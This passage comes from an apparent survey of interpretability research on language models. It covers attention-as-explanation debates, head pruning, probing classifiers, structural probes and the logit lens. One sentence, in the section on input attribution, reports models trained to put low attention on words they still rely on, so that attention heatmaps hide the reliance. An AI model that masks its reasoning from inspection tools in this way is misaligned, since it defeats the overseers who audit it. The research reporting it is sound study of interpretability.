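Here f(xⱼ) is the value vector of word j after the head's final matrix has transformed it, and ‖ ‖ means length. If "chase" has a weight of 0.67 and a vector of length 0.1, it contributes 0.067, while "dogs", with a weight of 0.24 and a vector of length 3, contributes 0.72. In BERT, separators have large weights but short vectors, so they contribute little. Common words also have shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights are no smaller. A heatmap of BERT's weights alone can therefore be badly misleading about what even a single head does.

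### Testing attention as an explanation

The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions concerned a simpler kind of model, in which a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text therefore has only one set of attention weights to show as a heatmap.

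Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news, hospital records, questions about texts, and pairs of sentences.

To measure agreement, they compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by leaving out one word at a time. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For film reviews from IMDb, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on roughly two-thirds of the pairs. For a model distinguishing posts about hockey from posts about baseball, τ was only about 0.1. Unimportant words in long texts could add noise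 to these figures, but on every dataset except one, gradients agreed with leave-one-out better than attention did.

Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights. One review contained the phrase "a waste of time", and the model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, with much of the attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed this output by 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For this review, they found a set that highlighted "was" instead of "waste". They found very different weights within this limit for many texts in every dataset, but there were exceptions. When a model detected diabetes in a hospital record, its prediction usually depended on a few words, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

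Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how earlier layers had processed the words. They set chosen weights to zero and scaled up the others to add to 1 again. For example, if the weight on "chase" in the head above were set to zero, the weight on "dogs" would rise from 0.24 to 0.73 and the weight on "cats" from 0.09 to 0.27.

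Removing the largest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the model's decision. Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights one after another until the decision changed, and compared different orders of removal. Removing the largest weights first took fewer steps than a random order, and ranking the weights by gradient often took even fewer. They tested 16 models in which a recurrent or convolutional network had mixed information between words before the attention layer. In each of these models, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

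### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's evidence on agreement convincing but objected to their altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had searched for altered weights independently of those parameters and separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce such weights. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests.

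One test gives every word equal weight and retrains the model. On two news datasets, this barely changed performance. On one of them, the F1 score fell from 0.964 to 0.960. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. These datasets were dropped because it makes little sense to debate whether attention explains a model's predictions if the model does not need attention. For diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

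Another test retrains the model from eight different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights were stable for short film reviews but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

A further test passes the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately, without any context. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this network too. The last test trains a whole new model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible:

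loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ rewards more unusual attention. On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter could train adversaries whose attention clearly differed from the original model's but whose accuracy was about the same. This confirmed part of Jain and Wallace's claim. However, the predictions changed more than they did with a separate search for new weights for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave an adversary's weights to the simpler network, whose F1 scores are in the table.

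| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped on every dataset. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on two of the four, but on the anemia dataset they did as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggested that helpful weights are hard to replace for anemia because a handful of words are especially informative. The anemia adversary's attention also differed less from the original's.

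### Which claims survive

The weights in these recurrent models carry information about words that another network can use. This does not show that they are faithful, because weights can help a second network without describing how the first one reached its answer. The adversaries do not settle whether attention is faithful either, because each is a different model that may compute its answer differently, and its attention could in principle be faithful to that computation. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should make anyone hoping for "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious.

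Attention weights ranked words by importance poorly in recurrent models and much better in simple ones. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the rank correlation (τ) between attention and gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on IMDb, and from about 0.42 to 0.81 for anemia. Serrano and Smith also found that attention ranked inputs about as well as gradients, or better, in models that did not mix information between words. In a recurrent network, the vector at the position of "waste" may contain information from the whole review, so a large weight there doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself was important.

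Mixing may also explain why shuffling the weights has so little effect. Bastings and Filippova report that Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found the vectors at different positions in such networks to be very similar. If three words have the values 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, any set of weights gives an average between 1.9 and 2.1. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained the network to keep the vectors different, removing large weights changed its decisions more easily.

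Whether attention weights explain a prediction also depends on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) argues that when the input is a single text, attention acts as a gate, scaling each word up or down, and that such weights do not show the reasons for a prediction. In translation, or when a model compares two texts, the weights also depend on the other text or on what the model has written so far. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones harms performance much more in these tasks, so findings from text classification may not apply to them.

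### Why transformers are a separate case

The three teams in the main dispute did not test transformers. Jain and Wallace tried the same softmax formula that transformers use and got similar results, but they applied it to the output of a recurrent network. Serrano and Smith wrote that attention with many heads might behave differently.

In the recurrent models, the prediction depends directly on one weighted average. The smaller BERT computes 144 sets of weights for each word, and each layer adds its results to the existing vectors, so information can also reach the output without passing through a given head. As a result, no single heatmap corresponds to the prediction. Each layer also mixes more context into the vector at each word's position. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that the original word usually remains the largest single contributor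 to that vector, but its share shrinks with depth. A large weight on "chase" in a late layer is therefore a weight on a mixture of "chase" and its context.

Brunner and colleagues also proved that in long texts, different weights can give exactly the same output. Suppose a head's value vectors have just one entry, and three words have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an average of 2, and so do 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. This happens whenever there are clearly more words than entries in a value vector. Value vectors in the smaller BERT model have 64 entries, and many inputs are longer than that. Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, which removed the peak on the separators in the middle layers.

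*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) replied that the proof largely ignores how a head computes its weights. It does so from queries and keys of limited length, so it cannot produce every set of weights that would give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter had similarly objected to weights that no trained model had computed. The corrected weights can also be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares of attention, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that avoids this. The displayed weights are still the ones the head used, but part of the pattern may have had no effect.

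### The case for input attribution

Bastings and Filippova thought the debate had overlooked the simpler question of why researchers didn't use gradients or similar methods instead of attention. The goal in most of the papers was to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Gradient methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and the removal of words are designed for this, and they take into account the whole path from input to output, while attention covers one step in the middle. Researchers had even judged attention by comparing it with gradients. Convenience is a weak argument for attention, because a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

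Danish Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to put little attention weight on certain words while still relying on them, which suggests that attention heatmaps could be abused to hide this reliance.

The argument establishes that attention is the wrong tool for explaining predictions, but not that attribution methods are reliable. Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that deleting words creates unnatural inputs, that some attribution methods had failed tests, and that a list of word scores can explain a deep network only in a narrow sense. They still considered the role of attention inside a model well worth studying. Clark and colleagues had made the same distinction, since they wanted to know what BERT had learned, not why it gave a particular answer.

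### Removing heads

Researchers can test whether a model needs an attention head by removing it. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig did this by setting a head's output to zero, without retraining the model. They tested an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer and a copy of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

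The translation model's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has 96 heads. Removing one at a time made a statistically significant difference for only eight of them, and four of those removals improved the translations. Most layers still worked with a single head, as long as the other layers stayed intact. The biggest exception was the last layer that connects the French output to the English input. Keeping only its best head lowered the model's score by 13.5 points from 36 on BLEU, which rates similarity to human translations from 0 to 100.

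These results do not mean that most heads are useless, because the remaining heads may make up for the loss of one. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those that scored lowest on

importance(h) = average over examples of |output of h · gradient of the loss for that output|

The gradient-times-input score can also be applied to an attention head to estimate its importance. Pruning heads by this score removed about 20% of them from a translation model and 40% from BERT without a noticeable loss, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster.

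Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, could remove far more because they continued training while they did so. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and added a penalty for open gates:

loss = translation loss + λ × Σ over heads of P(gate is open)

By the end of training, almost every gate was either fully open or fully closed. In a model that translated English news into Russian, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15 points. For film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25.

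Most of the remaining heads had roles that Voita and colleagues had already identified. Some attended to a neighboring word at least 90% of the time. Others followed a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object, clearly better than a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. All these roles were still present when only 17 heads were left. This supports inspecting attention patterns, because the heads with recognizable patterns were also the most important to the model's performance.

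Michel and colleagues measured how much a finished model depends on its heads, while Voita and colleagues measured how few heads are enough if the network can adapt through extra training. During this training, some roles moved to other heads, so the smaller network works somewhat differently from the original. For the smallest news model, training a network with equally few heads from the start gave worse translations than pruning, with a BLEU score of 28.4 instead of 28.9.

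### Attention patterns in 2025 and 2026

The main findings about heads have held up. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) treats it as established that some heads specialize in linguistic relations and that many others can be removed with little effect on performance. To explain both findings, it proposes that dividing the work among heads keeps different relations from interfering with one another, but that a head with too few dimensions cannot represent a relation properly. It also cites Nam and colleagues (2025), who used learned gates to identify which heads help and which interfere. A head's effect can depend on the context and on other heads, so a label such as "the direct-object head" may not describe everything the head does.

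Researchers have also studied the softmax as a cause of misleading patterns. Because the weights must add up to 1, a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no word is relevant, which fits Clark and colleagues' explanation of attention to the separators. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyzes this in a simplified mathematical model, where irrelevant heads make the attention maps noisy. One remedy adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. If three words all have a score of −3, the ordinary formula gives each a weight of 0.33, while the modified one gives each 0.04. With this change, the heads specialize more clearly, and the model needs only about one head for each hidden feature in the data.

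Attention weights explain a particular answer better when researchers first identify which head matters. In the tests by Sun and colleagues described earlier, the head that most favored an answer was a better guide to its source than a head in the last layer.

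## Probing classifiers and what they found in language models

Attention weights show how a head mixes the words of a text, but not what information the resulting vectors contain. To find out, researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a property of the text from a model's representations. If a probe can distinguish nouns from verbs in sentences it was not trained on, the representations must contain information that distinguishes them. Many researchers cited such results as evidence that BERT had learned grammar.

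### How probing works

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the procedure in terms of an original model f and a probe g. For parts of speech, the steps are:

1. Freeze f, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run sentences through f and save f_l(x), the representations at layer l. Each word comes with a label z, its part of speech.
3. Train g to predict z from f_l(x) on some of the sentences.
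4. Test g on the remaining sentences.

The original model maps an input to an output, f: x ↦ ŷ, and the probe maps a representation to a prediction of the property, g: f_l(x) ↦ ẑ. The two tasks can be quite different. In Belinkov's example, f classifies the sentiment of a text, while g predicts parts of speech from f's representations. He writes the probe's score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) because it depends on the probe, the original model, the original model's training data D_O, and the probe's labeled data D_P.

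Suppose the word "watch" appears in "she lost her watch" and in "they watch films", and a layer represents it as (2, 0.5) in the first sentence and (0.3, 1.5) in the second. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 1.5 and −1.2, so it classifies both uses correctly if a positive result means noun and a negative one means verb. Subtracting is the same as multiplying the two numbers by 1 and −1 and adding the results, and training finds such multipliers automatically. The smaller BERT model has 768 numbers in each vector, so a linear probe for 17 parts of speech has 17 × 768 = 13,056 multipliers, plus 17 constants.

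Belinkov points out that a probe's score means little without a comparison. Researchers compare it with the result of always guessing the most common label, or with the score of a probe on vectors that ignore context. They also probe copies of the network with random weights. These probes do surprisingly well because random mixing preserves a lot of information about the words. Researchers can use human performance or a model built for the task as an upper limit. A probe may also memorize each word's usual label, so they use control tasks to check for this.

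Researchers have interpreted good probe scores in several ways, often without defining their terms. Some took them to show that the representations were of high quality, others that the information was easy to extract, and others that the original model used it. Belinkov considers the last conclusion unjustified, because a probe can find information that the model does not use. Later methods test directly whether the model uses a property. Amnesic probing, for example, removes the property from the representations to see whether the model's predictions change.

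*Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) compared experiments that probed many models for parts of speech. Probes did better on the internal states of recurrent networks than on vectors that ignore context, as expected, since a word like "watch" can be a noun or a verb depending on context. Translation models contained more information about parts of speech than autoencoders, which only have to reproduce their input and may not need grammar to do so. Probes did not do much better on BERT than on ELMo, although BERT is larger and more complex.

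### Edge probing

Many properties belong to phrases or pairs of words rather than single words. *Edge probing*, which Tenney and others introduced in *What do you learn from context?* (2019), tests for them all in the same format. The probe receives the vectors of one or two marked stretches of text and predicts a label. The table shows possible examples, most from the sentence "The chef in Paris burned the soup because she was tired".

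| Task | Marked words | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "burned" | verb |
| Constituents | "burned the soup" | verb phrase |
| Dependencies | "chef" and "burned" | subject |
| Entities | "Paris" | place |
| Semantic roles | "burned" and "the soup" | thing acted on |
| Proto-roles | "burned" and "the chef" | was aware of the event |
| Coreference | "the chef" and "she" | same person |
| Relations | "burns" and "soup" in "burns from hot soup" | cause and effect |

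The probe has no access to the rest of the sentence, so to link "she" to "the chef" it must rely on what the model has stored in the vectors of those words. On tasks about syntax, models such as ELMo and BERT did much better than a baseline that ignores context, but on tasks about meaning the gain was comparatively small.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used these eight tasks to find where in BERT each kind of information appears. Older language software often worked as a pipeline, in which one program labeled parts of speech, another analyzed the grammar, and later ones worked out who did what to whom. Tenney and colleagues used two measures to test whether BERT's layers followed a similar order.

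For one measure, the probe receives a weighted average of all the layers:

hᵢ = γ × Σ over l of s_l × hᵢ at layer l

Here hᵢ is the vector for word i, and γ is a learned scaling factor. The probe learns the mixing weights s_l, which are positive and add up to 1, along with its other parameters. A large weight suggests that the layer is useful for the task. Tenney and colleagues summarize the weights as a weighted average of the layer numbers, Σ l × s_l.

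The other measure trains a series of probes. One has access only to layer 0, which contains the vectors for words or pieces of words before BERT has added any context. The next also has access to layer 1, and so on. The gain from layer l is the difference between two successive probes:

Δ_l = score with layers 0 to l − score with layers 0 to l − 1

expected layer = Σ l × Δ_l / Σ Δ_l, starting from layer 1

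Suppose a model has three layers, and a probe scores 0.80 with layer 0 alone, then 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added. The gains are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, so the expected layer is (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.01) / 0.15 = 1.4.

In the larger, 24-layer BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The smaller BERT had roughly the same order. Syntactic information tended to be concentrated in a few layers. For proto-roles and relations, the mixing weights were almost equal across the network, and the scores improved gradually through nearly all the layers.

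At layer 0, the probe already labeled 89% of parts of speech correctly. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can get far by learning it for each word. The expected layer leaves out everything the probe gets right at layer 0. The early position of parts of speech is therefore based only on the small share of words, such as "watch", whose label depends on the sentence.

The two measures also gave quite different layers. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues thought simple cues were enough for most examples, and only the difficult ones needed the higher layers.

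Individual sentences did not always follow the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers classified "toronto" as a place. In higher layers, after the probes had identified "toronto" as the one being "smoked", the label changed to organization, the correct label for a sports team. The model seemed to use information about meaning to correct an earlier, simpler decision.

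Other evidence suggested caution in interpreting such scores. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT. Probes had found plenty of information about names of people and places, but in another experiment, replacing the names in a text changed 85% of a BERT model's coreference decisions. If BERT had a general concept of a name, one would expect it to treat names as interchangeable, but it evidently did not. Some of its predictions also stayed the same when researchers shuffled the words or removed the subject and object. Rogers and colleagues thought BERT probably knows more syntax than it needs for its tasks.

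### The dispute over the order of the layers

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced Tenney and colleagues' results but doubted the explanation. Coreference often connects words that are far apart, while the words in a noun phrase are next to each other. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, it will seem to process coreference late whether or not coreference concerns meaning.

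To check this, they grouped the examples for seven tasks by context length, the distance from the first marked word to the last. They left out parts of speech. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

Context length could reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose the expected layer for dependencies is 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones, while for entities it is 4 for short examples and 7 for long ones. Dependencies come earlier at either length, but in a dataset with only long dependencies and short entities, dependencies get 6 and entities get 4. Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern in the smaller BERT, where dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities at every length, but a higher one when dependencies of length 9 or more were compared with entities of length 3 to 5.

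Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by varying the context length for each task, though the data still rule out most of the 5,040 possible rankings. A ranking from a single dataset therefore partly reflects the sentences in that dataset. They recommend comparing tasks at the same context length.

Niu, Lu and Penn concluded in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) that the evidence that BERT follows the order of the traditional pipeline was inconclusive. They correlated that order with the two measures used by Tenney and colleagues, and got 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the mixing weights. With eight tasks, a correlation of 0.319 could easily be chance.

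Niu and colleagues also objected to describing a task by its average layer. If the gains are the same in all 24 layers, the average layer is 12.5, although nothing special happens in the middle of the network. The tasks most concerned with meaning come close to this case. For six of the eight tasks, the largest single gain came from layer 1. Niu and colleagues thought the data were equally compatible with BERT holding all kinds of information in parallel throughout its layers, with information about meaning spread more evenly.

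They had similar doubts about a study by Jawahar and colleagues (2019), which had placed surface information such as sentence length in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. In the study's results for the smaller BERT, scores on all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9. Some differences between layers were also tiny, such as the 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11 at identifying the tense of a sentence.

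Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, that learns which layers and words to use for each sentence. They trained it from 20 random starting points. Surface information was in the lower layers, but syntax and meaning were not clearly separated. The layer the probe relied on most changed from sentence to sentence and from one starting point to another. The words it relied on were more consistent and made sense. To identify tense, for example, it used the verb or its ending. GridLoc uses attention weights to select layers and words, so some of the doubts about attention also apply to it.

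In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) looked for an order without training a probe. Penn had also worked on the 2022 critique. For a given token, the three researchers checked whether the vectors in a layer that point in a similar direction tend to be shorter or longer than the others. The token is a repelling magnet if those vectors are shorter and an attracting magnet if they are longer. The magnet's strength is R², the share of the variation in length that direction accounts for.

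Researchers examined 100 paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2 and three models from 2024 and 2025 with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In the early layers, the repelling magnets were mostly punctuation and function words, such as "the" and "was". The correlation between magnet strength and whether a word was a function or content word reached 0.8. The correlation declined in deeper layers, where many magnets changed from repelling to attracting.

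To test whether the magnets matter, they trained copies of BERT further for a task, then replaced the strong magnets in one layer with zeros. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen vectors. The table shows the percent accuracy at labeling parts of speech and at classifying sentiment as positive or negative.

| Vectors replaced | Parts of speech | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
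| None | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Random, layer 1 | 74.0 | 77.9 |
| Repelling magnets, layer 1 | 6.8 | 61.1 |
| Random, layer 2 | 78.5 | 83.8 |
| Repelling magnets, layer 2 | 11.3 | 80.8 |
| Random, layer 12 | 92.9 | 90.4 |
| Attracting magnets, layer 12 | 90.2 | 69.6 |

Liu and colleagues report 94.9% for parts of speech after some late replacements but 91.5% for the unaltered model, so the figures for unaltered models may be in the wrong columns. Swapping them would not affect the main comparison.

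Only the replacement in layer 1 pushed part-of-speech accuracy below 10%, and it also reduced sentiment accuracy to 61.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Layer 2 gives better evidence of a difference between the tasks, because replacing the magnets there ruined part-of-speech labeling but affected sentiment hardly more than random replacements did. In layer 12, the pattern was reversed.

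These experiments show that part-of-speech labeling depends on certain vectors in the early layers, which a probe could not have shown. They do not show that BERT computes the grammar there, because function words are easy to recognize from the words themselves, and removing their vectors early makes them unavailable to every later layer. Liu and colleagues tested removal only on BERT, after the further training, with one syntactic and one semantic task. The results therefore support a broad difference between early and late layers, but not the detailed order from constituents through dependencies and semantic roles to coreference.

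### Finding whole parse trees

An edge probe labels words that the researcher has already marked. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether a model's vectors contain the grammatical structure of a whole sentence.

Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef has no food, not the store. A parse tree shows this by linking "was" directly to "chef", while the path from "was" to "store" has four links. The number of links between every pair of words is enough to reconstruct the tree, because words one link apart are neighbors in it.

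Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for distances between vectors that match distances in the tree. Since the vectors also contain much that has nothing to do with syntax, the probe first multiplies them by a matrix B, which can pick out the relevant part:

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words from the same layer. Training adjusts B to minimize the average difference between this squared distance and the number of links, over all pairs of words in thousands of sentences with known trees.

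The tree for "The chef ran" links "The" to "chef" and "chef" to "ran". Suppose B places the three words at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| "The", "chef" | 1 | 1² + 0² = 1 |
| "chef", "ran" | 1 | 0² + 1² = 1 |
| "The", "ran" | 2 | 1² + 1² = 2 |

The squared distances match the tree exactly. To recover the tree from the distances, a program connects all the words using the shortest possible total distance. Here it connects the two pairs with distance 1.

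Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked considerably better in practice, and geometry suggests a reason. If a verb has three dependents in the parse tree, each is one link from the verb and two links from the other dependents. With ordinary distances, two dependents can match these counts only if they lie on directly opposite sides of the verb, and three points can't all be opposite one another. With squared distances, every link can be a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links between them, whatever the shape of the tree.

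A separate probe identifies which of two linked words depends on the other, which distances do not show. It matches the squared length of each transformed vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖², to the word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root of the tree. In "The chef ran", the depths are 2, 1 and 0.

The table shows results for sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The middle column gives the percentage of links in the correct tree that the distance probe found, ignoring direction, and the last column shows how often the depth probe identified the root.

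| Representation | Correct links | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Weighted averages of those vectors over the sentence | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Those vectors after a recurrent layer with random weights | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
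| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

ELMo's advantage of 17 points over the random layer must come from its training, because both networks process the same word vectors and the probe has the same form. But the probe itself can be large. For the larger BERT, B can have 1,024 × 1,024 entries, which is more than a million numbers fitted to known trees. Hewitt and Manning also tried smaller matrices and found no further improvement beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, so the information about trees takes up only a fraction of the space.

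Limisiewicz and Mareček describe how Chi and colleagues extended the method to a version of BERT trained on many languages. A probe trained on one language could find trees in another, with results at least 6.9 points above the baselines, although a probe trained on the language itself always did better. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), a probe that uses a nonlinear measure of distance did better than the linear one, which suggests that the linear probe misses some information about syntax.

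The results also depend on which grammatical theory the correct trees follow, so a low score can reflect the choice of theory made by the people who drew the trees. Linguists disagree about whether "in" depends on "park" in the phrase "in the park", or the other way around. In most languages, BERT and ELMo were a better match for trees in which function words such as "in" depend on content words such as "park" than for trees in which content words depend on function words.

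### Nonsense words and larger models

A probe may find the right links between words without any information about grammar. In "the chef burns the soup", anyone who knows the words can guess that the chef does the burning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by replacing words with invented ones that have the same grammatical form, as in "the fleeb skirps the drobe". They trained probes on normal English and tested them on normal and invented-word sentences with identical syntax trees. A probe that relied only on grammar should do equally well on both.

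The tests covered the larger versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on the nonsense sentences when the probe was trained to produce the correct tree instead of the correct distances. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combined simple word vectors with each word's position.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell evaluated the structural probe by the rank correlation between its predicted distances and the true distances. Their baseline was the most common tree for each sentence length, which requires no information about the words. BERT's correlation exceeded the baseline's by 0.078 on normal sentences and by 0.037 on nonsense sentences. RoBERTa's margin fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for a simple chain linking each word to the next.

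The drop shows that the probes had relied partly on the meanings of words, but it does not show how much grammar the models represent, because the probes had never encountered nonsense sentences in training. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had too few invented words to train them on any. Rogers and colleagues also cite evidence, obtained without a probe, that BERT's choice of a missing verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, even in meaningless sentences.

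Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also pointed out how little these probes have to predict. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if one ignores the direction and type of the links, and some are much more common than others. Including directions and 36 link types raises the number to more than a billion.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues retested the structural probe on the larger version of BERT and on two 2023 models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. They also tested a newer version, the Polar Probe, which uses angles between vectors to predict the type and direction of a link between words. Both probes did clearly better than measuring distances between the untransformed vectors, and far better than linking words by their position.

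The probes were much more accurate on links between nearby words, which the averages did not show. When Diego-Simón and colleagues inserted adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 points. The probes also had difficulty with links deep in a parse tree, and at a depth of 10 they did no better than the untransformed vectors.

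Even a short phrase between subject and verb could cause errors in probes. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", where "cabinet" stands next to the verb, the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to both nouns. It did worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so that the verb's form did not show which was its subject.

A word's predictability had little effect on accuracy. This is consistent with the nonsense-word test, because an unexpected real word still has a familiar representation, which an invented word lacks. Diego-Simón and colleagues could not tell whether the errors came from the probes or the models. Most links in the probes' training data connect neighboring words, so the probes may have learned to favor such links. The models might also represent syntax in a form that no linear probe can extract, or might not represent the whole tree.

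*Derivational Probing* (2025) combined the structural probe with the expected layer to see how BERT builds up a parse tree. It used single-clause sentences such as "The concert caused a major stir". Links within small phrases, such as "a major stir", appeared in lower layers than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. This fits the idea that BERT works from small phrases toward the whole sentence. But the words in a small phrase are usually close together, so the distance between words could explain part of the difference, as Slobodkin and colleagues had found for other tasks.

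### Fill-in-the-blank tests and the logit lens

Two other methods use the model's own word predictions instead of training a classifier. One of them tests BERT's factual knowledge with sentences such as "Dante was born in ___", since BERT was trained to fill in hidden words. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the researcher checks whether the right answer ranks first. Petroni and colleagues used this method in 2019 and found, according to Rogers and colleagues, that for some types of facts BERT could compete with methods that rely on a knowledge base, a database of facts.

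A wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact, because the result depends on how the sentence is worded. Other researchers therefore developed ways to find better wordings automatically. The simplest form of the test is also limited to single-token answers.

BERT could answer a factual question correctly by guessing. Poerner and colleagues (2019) found that it predicted that people with Italian-sounding names were Italian, even when they were not, so a test with many Italians called Rossi or Bianchi would overstate how many facts it had learned. BERT could also recall facts without being able to combine them. Forbes and colleagues (2019) found that it could predict that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people.

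A fill-in-the-blank test looks only at the model's final answer. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, shows what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. GPT-2 normally turns its last vector into a prediction by rescaling it, multiplying it by a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and applying a softmax. The values before the softmax are called logits. The lens does the same with the vector h_l from an earlier layer:

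prediction at layer l = softmax(W × rescaled h_l)

This is reasonable because all the layers add to the same vector, so the vector at layer l is an unfinished version of the final one. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, and W has the rows (2, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 2) for "Rome". If we leave out the rescaling, a middle vector of (1, 0.5) gives logits of 2 and 1, so "Paris" has a probability of 73%. If later layers change the vector to (2, 0.5), the logits become 4 and 1, and the probability rises to 95%. In GPT-2, sensible guesses often appeared around the middle of the network, and later layers refined them.

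The lens relies on earlier layers representing words the same way as the last one. If an earlier layer stored the two numbers in reverse order, as (0.5, 1), and a later layer swapped them, the lens would show "Rome" even though the earlier layer contains the information for "Paris". The lens also shows only what a layer contributes to the next word, so it can miss information the model stores for other purposes.

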